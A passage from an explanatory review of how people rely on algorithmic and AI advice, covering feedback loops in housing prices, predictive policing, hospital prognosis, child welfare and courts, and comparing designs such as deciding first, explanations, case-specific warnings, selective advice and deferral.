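| Police | Places where crime is likely | Where to patrol | Crimes that officers find or residents report | Those records, in new forecasts |
| Hospital | A patient's chance of survival | Whether to treat | Survival or death | Those outcomes, if developers retrain |
| Child welfare | A risk score for a reported family | Whether to investigate | Children taken into care, new reports | Those outcomes, if developers retrain |
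| Court | A risk score for a defendant | Release, bail or sentence | New offences | A longer criminal record at the next arrest |

The housing market is the only setting where researchers have observed every link in the loop. For police and hospitals, most of the evidence on the full loop comes from simulations. In child welfare and the courts, researchers have observed how people respond to the advice, but not the effects of later retraining.

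### House prices on Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, displays an estimated value for about 104 million homes. A seller can look at their home's estimate when they set an asking price. Zillow then uses the asking and selling prices to update its estimates for that home and comparable ones.

Zillow's estimates of home values would rise along with prices even if nobody looked at the estimates, because both reflect the home's features. Fu, Jin and Liu (*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, 2023) therefore studied three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, which made estimates jump although the homes had not changed. In Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1% higher estimate led sellers to ask for 0.73% more. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher estimate also raised the selling price by 0.08%.

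Each of these effects passes on only part of an error, so the error shrinks with each trip around the loop. Zillow also averages the prices of several comparable homes, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, disturbances soon faded. Real prices behaved the same way after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. They became unusually high in some postcodes and unusually low in others, but the gaps closed within a few months.

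Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, agree that errors about individual homes fade, but they describe a second loop that runs through Zillow's confidence in its estimates. They estimate that raising a displayed estimate by $10,000 adds about $1,500 to the selling price. Suppose Zillow's estimates are typically 10% away from what homes would sell for if nobody saw the estimates. If buyers and sellers move 15% of the way towards the estimate, Zillow measures a gap of only 8.5%. It can then display a narrower range around each estimate. People then rely on the estimates more, and the measured gap narrows again. In the model, this can continue until selling prices match the estimates exactly and no longer reflect what buyers want.

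Malik and Manzoor used real data to confirm that prices and estimates affect each other, but nobody has observed the outcome their model predicts. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, its average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, yet the ranges it displayed became wider. Perhaps the earlier ranges had been too narrow, which would fit the idea of overconfidence. Fu and colleagues tracked prices rather than confidence, so their test could have missed a second loop involving overconfidence.

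### Patrols that find crime where they look

In policing, the loop depends on which crimes officers are present to see. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) modelled a force that sends one officer each day to one of two districts. The chance of choosing a district equals its share of all recorded crime, and the officer can record crime only in the district they visit.

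Suppose officers find a crime on 20% of visits to district A and 40% of visits to district B. Both districts start with 10 recorded crimes, and each round has 100 visits. On average, the first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Visits to A and B | New crimes recorded in A and B | Total recorded in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 10 and 20 | 20 and 30 |
| 2 | 40 and 60 | 8 and 24 | 28 and 54 |
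| 3 | 34 and 66 | 7 and 26 | 35 and 80 |
| 4 | 30 and 70 | 6 and 28 | 41 and 108 |

B has two thirds of the crime, so patrols in proportion to crime would make two thirds of their visits there. B's share of visits passes that level in the fourth round and reaches 81% by the eleventh. The records exaggerate the difference in crime because B has both more crime per visit and more visits.

Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%, but this can take a very long time. With those two rates and equal starting records, the quieter district's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting size before the other district received 90% of the patrols. The shift is much faster in systems that stop counting old records, such as PredPol, the commercial system they examined. If the two districts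 have the same crime rate, neither ends up with every patrol, but the split depends on chance and on the starting records. A district that police watched more closely in the past therefore tends to keep more patrols.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. In the example, if reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' own discoveries, B's share settles at about 73%, which is closer to two thirds but still too high.

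Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to discard a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that police visit more often. In the fourth round, the force would discard 70% of the 28 crimes from B and 30% of the 6 from A. That leaves about 8.4 from B and 4.2 from A, which matches the true ratio of two to one.

The researchers tested the model in a simulation of two districts of Oakland, California, using past incident records and estimates of drug use. No officers in Oakland followed its forecasts. The simulation assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Estimated drug use would justify sending 57% of patrols to the busier district, but when only officers' discoveries counted, the simulated force ended up sending all of them there. With the repair, the split settled near the correct level.

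In a field trial in Los Angeles, an algorithm chose 20 places to patrol on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The trial, described in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two kinds of day. It did not examine where patrols concentrated after the algorithm had been used for a long time. Both kinds of day also took place in the same city, so any lasting effect of the algorithm on crime records could have affected both.

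Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting from real crime records. They compared predictive systems with hot-spot policing, an older method that uses simple statistics to send officers where past crime was highest. Both became biased, so going back to the older method would not remove the loop. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the loop led to extra officers being sent to White neighbourhoods, whereas in an earlier simulation of Oakland they went to minority and low-income ones. The direction of the bias seems to depend on a city's records.

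### When a forecast decides who gets treated

Like the bank's prediction of default, a medical forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

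Suppose there are 200 patients, and radiotherapy does not lengthen the lives of those with slow-growing tumours:

| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive at six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model appears to improve. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. This measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with the worse forecast now die even more often.

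A different check, comparing predicted survival with actual survival, would reveal the problem at first. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. If developers then retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 20%, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 20% survive. The model then passes both checks, and the hospital no longer collects data on how these patients do with radiotherapy.

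Rising accuracy can also be a good sign. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and began treating patients who were forecast to do well, the same rise would mean the treatment was helping them. A hospital therefore can't interpret the change without knowing whom it treated before. Van Amsterdam's results come from mathematics and numerical experiments, and no hospital is known to have harmed patients in exactly this way. But the policy is realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores to avoid treating people with small cell lung cancer when they expect treatment to be futile.

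### When a warning works

A successful warning can make a good model look wrong. Suppose 100 intensive care patients have the same dangerous pattern of test results, and 40 would die under normal care. The model flags all 100, and doctors save 10 of the 40. The records then show only 30 deaths, and the 10 saved patients look like false alarms. The next version of the model, trained on these records, underestimates how dangerous the pattern is.

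Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. They set each version of a model to catch 90% of deaths and assumed that doctors would prevent 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. Over repeated retraining, the model's average specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell from 60% to 48%, which raised false alarms from 400 to 520 per 1,000 survivors. When they assumed that doctors would prevent half of the predicted deaths, specificity fell to 41%. According to I.M. Matters (2023), the published study found that a model could lose between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining.

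Another assumption may partly explain why preventing so few deaths did so much damage. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for up to 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe, to represent people whom doctors neglected because of a reassuring forecast. These patients looked healthy, so a new version of the model that had to catch 90% of deaths would need to flag many more healthy-looking people. If real doctors rarely neglect patients in this way, the loss could be smaller.

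One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later built a separate one to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. Preventing 5% of the correctly predicted injuries removed 18 of these deaths from the records and lowered the second model's specificity from 63% to 58%. Preventing half removed 185 and lowered it to 54%. The second model's developers might never suspect the cause, because the patients' records would not show that a different model had changed their care.

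### Why hospital and school records rarely show the loop

These medical examples are simulations partly because real records seldom allow anything better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that health systems still make limited use of such models. When they do use one, its accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to a loop. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* lists changes in the patients and in how common the outcome is as the two main causes of declining accuracy. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used model for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) produced more alerts, probably because the patients were different. A hospital that saw only the falling accuracy could not tell whether its patients had changed or its doctors were preventing the predicted outcome.

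From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a score for each middle-school student's risk of dropping out, calculated from more than 40 facts about the student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. If a high-risk student graduated, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or a teacher had stepped in.

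In a feedback loop observed at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, a language model advised clinicians, and its developers changed the tool in response to how clinicians used it. In the first version of AI Consult, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases, gave 64 of the model's replies the top mark and rated none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Korom and colleagues describe how Penda then redesigned the tool to check every visit automatically.

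The later fall in red alerts at Penda creates a recording problem like the one Vaid and colleagues simulated. If clinicians learn to avoid an error before the tool can flag it, the records show a visit with no alert. Someone who judged the tool by how many errors it caught would conclude that it was becoming less useful, even though clinicians were learning from it.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

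Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that displays a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will enter care or that someone will report the family again. If the score for entering care was 18 or higher, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong information into some of the calculations.

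*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff dismissed 34% of all reports the tool marked as mandatory, but 43% of those it marked only because of the fault. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Among the reports they investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

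Staff made some use of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The staff did much better than participants in most experiments with deliberately wrong advice. Unlike participants in the heart-sound experiment, they had other evidence: the caller's account and the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well.

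The county did not assign the errors at random, and most were small. The corrected score is also only a better prediction, not a measure of whether the child was actually safe. The study shows that staff used other information when the score was wrong, but it does not show that they realised the score was faulty.

Overrides like these could also protect the data used to train later versions of the tool, which learns partly from whether children enter care after an investigation. If staff accept a score that is too low and dismiss the report, that report does not lead to the child entering care, and the low score then looks correct in the data.

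*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more recent randomised trial, which gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for a random selection of 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children in cases with the score, although the teams did not investigate more cases overall or more of the high-scoring families. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed.

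Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams using the score did better than either the teams or the algorithm would have done alone. That would be a rare case of complementarity in a real institution, but they had to estimate the algorithm's results because legal and practical constraints prevented it from making the decisions itself.

The trial also shows why even good field experiments can miss a loop. The same pool of about 170 workers handled cases with and without the score. If the score taught them to ask better questions, they could have asked those questions in every case, and the comparison would not have captured that improvement. Randomly assigning cases measures how the advice affects individual decisions, but not changes in the staff or the data that affect both groups.

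### Judges who depart from the score

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for some offenders in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores affected sentences. Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who scored just too high. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The overall share of nonviolent offenders who were incarcerated did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

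Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who tend to get high risk scores because young people reoffend more often. If judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It rose by 4. These departures from the score are not necessarily under-reliance, because the score predicts only reoffending, while judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

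Judges also used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges did not find them useful. In this adaptation loop, experience reduced reliance, whereas much of the concern about AI advisers is that reliance will grow.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides after an arrest whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores calculated from the person's age and criminal history. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that providing this information had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

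*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a judge's decisions became more accurate when the judge saw an AI assessment's recommendations. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the assessment recommended it in more than a third.

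Measuring the accuracy of bail decisions is difficult because nobody can observe what a person who had to pay bail would have done if released without payment. Researchers can get around this by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the score. Suppose 15 of every 100 defendants are released without payment and reoffend when the judge does not see the score, and 12 of every 100 do when the judge sees it. Both groups should contain the same number of people who would reoffend if released without payment, so the judge must have required bail from 3 more of these people per 100 defendants when shown the score. This difference does not depend on how many such people there are in total.

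Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following the assessment automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have reoffended. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions less accurate. The trial covered only one judge. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah. It adds an AI analysis of the written statements that justify each arrest, because they contain information the scores leave out.

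*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, likewise concludes that such systems have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. When an adviser has little influence, neither its good advice nor its errors change decisions much. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation brought the judge's decisions into line with it in only about 6 more cases per 100, so a mistake in the assessment would have changed few decisions and few of the records that a later version of the tool might learn from.

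## Which designs help people weigh advice correctly?

Many designs for reducing over-reliance make people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. To help people weigh advice correctly, a design has to widen the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

The person in the earlier example of 100 cases accepted 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. Suppose one design makes this person more sceptical of all advice, and another helps them recognise errors:

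| Design | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score if the AI is right on 90% | Score if the AI is right on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 88.5 | 62.5 |
| More scepticism | 80% | 39% | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| Better discrimination | 95% | 39% | 91.6 | 78.0 |

Both designs reduce over-reliance by the same amount, so they would look equally good in a study that measured only over-reliance. As with the sceptics in Beck's experiment, rejecting more advice raises the score when half the advice is wrong (by 8 points here) but lowers it when the AI is usually right.

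*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compared five designs with 290 participants, used two measures from signal detection theory that keep these effects apart. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, c, is how readily they say yes. Applied to advice:

d′ = Z(share of right advice accepted) − Z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. In the table, d′ is about 1.1 in the first two rows and 1.9 in the third. More scepticism changes only the criterion.

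### Deciding first

One design requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. It is a kind of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. People who have already worked through a case can compare their own answer with the AI's, so they should be less likely to anchor on the advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations displayed with the AI's recommendation did. People tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The forcing designs helped people with a high "need for cognition" most, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard.

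Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not help, even when the AI failed completely.

The task may explain part of the difference. The 2021 experiment was about nutrition, where people can reason from everyday knowledge, while the physicians had little information besides a recording. A first answer also helps people check the AI's advice only if they trust that answer, and the physicians lost confidence in theirs sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

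The experiments also made different comparisons. As Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, the 2021 paper combined the results of several forcing designs, so it does not show that deciding first works by itself. Chance may also partly explain the later result, because Schlicker's experiment had only 24 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of deciding first in the last block runs from a gain of roughly 2 points to a loss of 27. This result gives reason to doubt a large benefit but does not establish that deciding first does harm.

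A larger trial with a working AI also found little difference between showing clinicians the AI's answer first and having them answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, though, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

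For clinicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer, seeing it raised their score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, although that difference could also be due to chance.

The order affected the AI's answers as well. Clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to ignore them while forming its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A safer design would have the AI answer without seeing the clinician's answer, then hide its own until the clinician had committed to one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further and replace advice with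 separate human and AI judgements that are combined afterwards. They report that this makes the results more accurate.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Kokje and colleagues tested two related designs. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer. They asked on 27% of pairs, and were more likely to follow the answer when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. Without advice, they did worse on pairs the AI had got right and better on pairs it had got wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

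In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Judging from the published percentages, they switched in about 59% of disagreements when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad fairly well when they reconsidered after a disagreement.

However, the person and the AI made the same mistake on about a quarter of the AI's errors, so no disagreement appeared in those cases. People's final answers matched 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. They also matched slightly more of its right answers, 96% compared with 94%. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy was about the same, at 93.2% and 92.3% respectively.

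### Explanations

An explanation gives people a way to check advice, but it can also make the advice more convincing. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, found signs of both effects among 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations were directly associated with accepting fewer wrong recommendations. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and made them hold it more responsible for the result, which was associated with accepting more wrong recommendations.

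Vasconcelos (2022) argues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefits. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much they over-relied on the AI. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations helped only when checking took less effort than solving the task. For example, following a route drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one, which might mean trying many dead ends.

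In simple terms, checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of an error > cost of checking

If an error sets someone back by the equivalent of five minutes' work and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check that finds every error is worth spending up to 30 seconds on. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the same check is worth at most 3 seconds. People may therefore stop reading an AI's explanations as it improves, even though the explanations haven't changed.

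*AI Watchdog* describes research in which people checked a data analysis more successfully when the AI divided it into steps and assumptions that they could edit. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when they were shown part of a solution than when they were given no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

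Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

| Format | AI's first choice right | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
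| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table show how acceptance varied with whether the accompanying explanation was right.

Showing radiologists a list of five possible diagnoses seems to have made them much worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can look complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. When radiologists saw the AI's reasoning along with its diagnosis, they accepted more right diagnoses than when they saw the diagnosis alone, but they did not reject more wrong ones.

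Part of the advantage also came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. On cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the diagnosis alone. The wrong diagnoses came from only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so some may have been harder to spot than others. The study is good evidence that format matters, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helped people catch errors.

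Explanations can also describe the adviser instead of the case. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on real defendants. An AI gave them recommendations that were right half the time. In one condition, a chart also showed how biased the AI supposedly was against a racial group.

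Agreement with the AI fell from 58.9% to 56.6% when the chart was present, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy stayed at about 60%. These figures imply that people accepted 68% of right advice and 49% of wrong advice without the chart, and 66% and 47% with it. The chart could hardly have helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the researchers generated it at random and balanced it across right and wrong recommendations.

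Daish and colleagues report that decisions were fairer with AI and fairest with the chart, but the unequal numbers of decisions in each condition could explain most of this trend. The average gap in a participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates was 27 points without AI, 17 with it and 11 with the chart. Participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in these conditions, respectively, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time regardless of race would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter, but this calculation suggests otherwise. Participants also rated the system less usable with the chart, at 65 out of 100 compared with 73 without it.

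### Warnings about the particular case

A warning can help people tell good advice from bad if it appears mainly when the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

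Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green traffic light. Three language models from different families rated each recommendation, and the light reflected their average rating. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss from wrong advice in Qazi's first trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians.

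The result does not prove that physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. Half the recommendations were wrong, as in the example at the start of this section, where general scepticism alone raised the score by 8 points. The traffic light probably did help physicians tell the difference, since it gave them information about each case, but separate scores for the right and wrong recommendations would be better evidence. The trial also tested the light and the general accuracy figure together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

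The light would be less useful if the rating models made the same mistakes as the adviser. Suppose an adviser makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and physicians catch 3 of them without a light. With a light, they reject 90% of the wrong advice marked red and 10% of the wrong advice marked green. If the rating models share s of the adviser's errors and mark those green, the number of errors caught is:

0.9 × (10 − s) + 0.1 × s = 9 − 0.8s

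If the models share none of the errors, physicians catch 9. If they share 5 errors, physicians catch 5, and if they share 8, physicians catch only 2.6, fewer than they would with no light. Green lights could still help physicians accept correct advice, but they would also make the shared errors more convincing.

The researchers had planted the errors in the trial, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models are more likely to share mistakes that arise naturally, as Spiro found when comparing forecasts from three companies' systems. Averaging can also hide a useful low rating. If two models rate a wrong diagnosis at 90 out of 100 and the third rates it at 30, the average is 70. Showing the lowest rating would make the third model's result visible, but would also cause more false alarms.

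### Advising only when it is likely to help

Another way to improve discrimination is to have software decide when people see advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, began with data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of their release. People always saw an algorithm's prediction after making their own. Their initial prediction was closer to the truth than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's prediction made theirs worse.

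Noti and Chen trained a second model to predict when advice would help, using the facts of the case, the algorithm's prediction and the person's first answer. They tested it with 1,096 people recruited online, who each made 50 predictions. Each prediction scored 1 minus the squared error, so predicting a 30% risk for a defendant who did not violate the terms scored 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Average score |
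|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always, after deciding first | 0.770 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was actually closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The model chose correctly whether to show advice 74% of the time, and showed it in 37% of cases. With its help, people did about as well on this measure as the algorithm alone, which scored 0.80. They did better than the algorithm on another measure. The last row is an upper limit, since no real system knows the outcome in advance.

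People also followed the advice more closely when they saw it less often. On average, they moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's prediction in the selective condition, compared with 32% when they always saw it. Among people who saw advice at random times, those who happened to see less of it followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". They suspect that constant advice becomes easy to ignore.

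Selective advice also preserved people's useful habit of predicting zero risk for some defendants. Without advice, people did this for about 10% of defendants, and these predictions were more accurate than their other predictions. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw every one of its predictions almost stopped doing so.

Participants missed more violations with selective advice, rating 51% of the defendants who went on to violate their terms as low risk, compared with 42% under constant advice. But they also wrongly rated fewer of the other defendants as high risk, 23% compared with 38%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7 with selective advice and 0.5 with constant advice, so selective advice made people better at telling the two kinds of defendant apart. A court that cares most about missed violations might still prefer constant advice.

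People may also learn to treat the system's silence as approval. If the person and the algorithm make the same mistake, the system won't show its prediction, and the person may become more confident in the error.

### Allowing for whether people will follow advice

Advice is useful only if people act on it, and reading it takes time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, therefore built a system that considers both. In simple form, it should advise when:

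chance of acceptance × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy) > cost of considering the advice

Suppose the cost of an interruption is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy:

| Case | AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain | Advise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult for the person | 90% | 60% | 50% | 15 points | Yes |
| Easy for both | 90% | 85% | 90% | 4.5 points | No |
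| Person is stubborn | 90% | 60% | 10% | 3 points | No |
| Difficult for the AI | 70% | 80% | 90% | −9 points | No |

This version assumes that people are equally likely to accept right and wrong advice. If they can tell the two apart, the gain from advising is larger.

Wolczynski and colleagues estimate how likely a person is to accept advice, based partly on the person's confidence, since confident people are less likely to accept advice that contradicts them. Their system did better than similar ones that didn't account for this likelihood, but they tested it only with simulated people.

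*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to a series of decisions, such as a driver's turns on a journey. At each step, the system either recommends an action or leaves the person alone. The developers set a penalty for each recommendation. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy then gives advice only when advising now and continuing with the best possible advice would improve the expected result by at least the penalty, compared with leaving the person alone throughout.

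When people often reject advice, the best action to recommend may differ from the best action to take. Suppose one route would save a driver 10 minutes, but the driver would accept it only 20% of the time. Another would save 6 minutes, and the driver would accept it 70% of the time. Recommending the first route would save an average of 2 minutes, while recommending the second would save 4.2.

A system designed this way may give people only the advice they are willing to accept. A doctor who sees only the second-best treatment cannot know that the system rated another one higher. Noti and Chen avoid this by training one model only to predict risk accurately and using another only to decide whether to show that prediction.

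Chen and colleagues also assume that a person's habits and willingness to follow advice stay the same, but the scarcity effect suggests otherwise. If a system advises less often because people rarely listen, they may start listening more, which would make the system's estimate of their compliance out of date.

### Deferring to the person

A system that learns to defer decides some cases itself, without human review, and passes the others to a person. Chen and colleagues use "defer" differently, to mean that the system stays silent. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that learning to defer removes the problem of whether people will accept advice, because each case has only one decision-maker.

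The simplest rule is for the AI to hand a case to the person when the person is more likely to be right. Suppose that in 70 routine cases the AI is right 98% of the time and the person 88%, while in 30 unusual cases the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 85%. The AI alone gets about 90 of the 100 cases right and the person alone about 87. If the AI decides the routine cases and the person decides the unusual ones, they get about 94 right.

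Developers can also train the AI with this division in mind. Everett and colleagues describe a study of metastatic breast cancer in which researchers trained a model to do best where pathologists were weakest and taught it when to defer to them.

Deferral depends on the system recognising which cases are unusual. It is also unsuitable where the law requires a person to make every decision. As Bainbridge warned about automated factories, it leaves the person with the hardest cases and no practice on the easy ones. If the person's accuracy on the unusual cases fell below 70%, passing those cases on would make the results worse.

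### Better judgement or less acceptance?

Telling people that an AI is less accurate lowers their acceptance of its advice without improving their judgement. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants heard different accuracy figures for the same face-matching AI. Participants followed it less when they heard a low figure, although its real accuracy had not changed. Such a figure can correct excessive trust, but it does not show which answers are wrong.

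Selective advice has the best experimental support for improving discrimination, although much of the improvement comes from the software's choice of when to show advice. Explanations can help when they make an answer quick to check, and warnings can help when they come from a source whose errors differ from the adviser's. The evidence is mixed on having people decide before they see the advice. Deciding first can help them assess disagreements, but it doesn't protect them when they make the same mistake as the AI.

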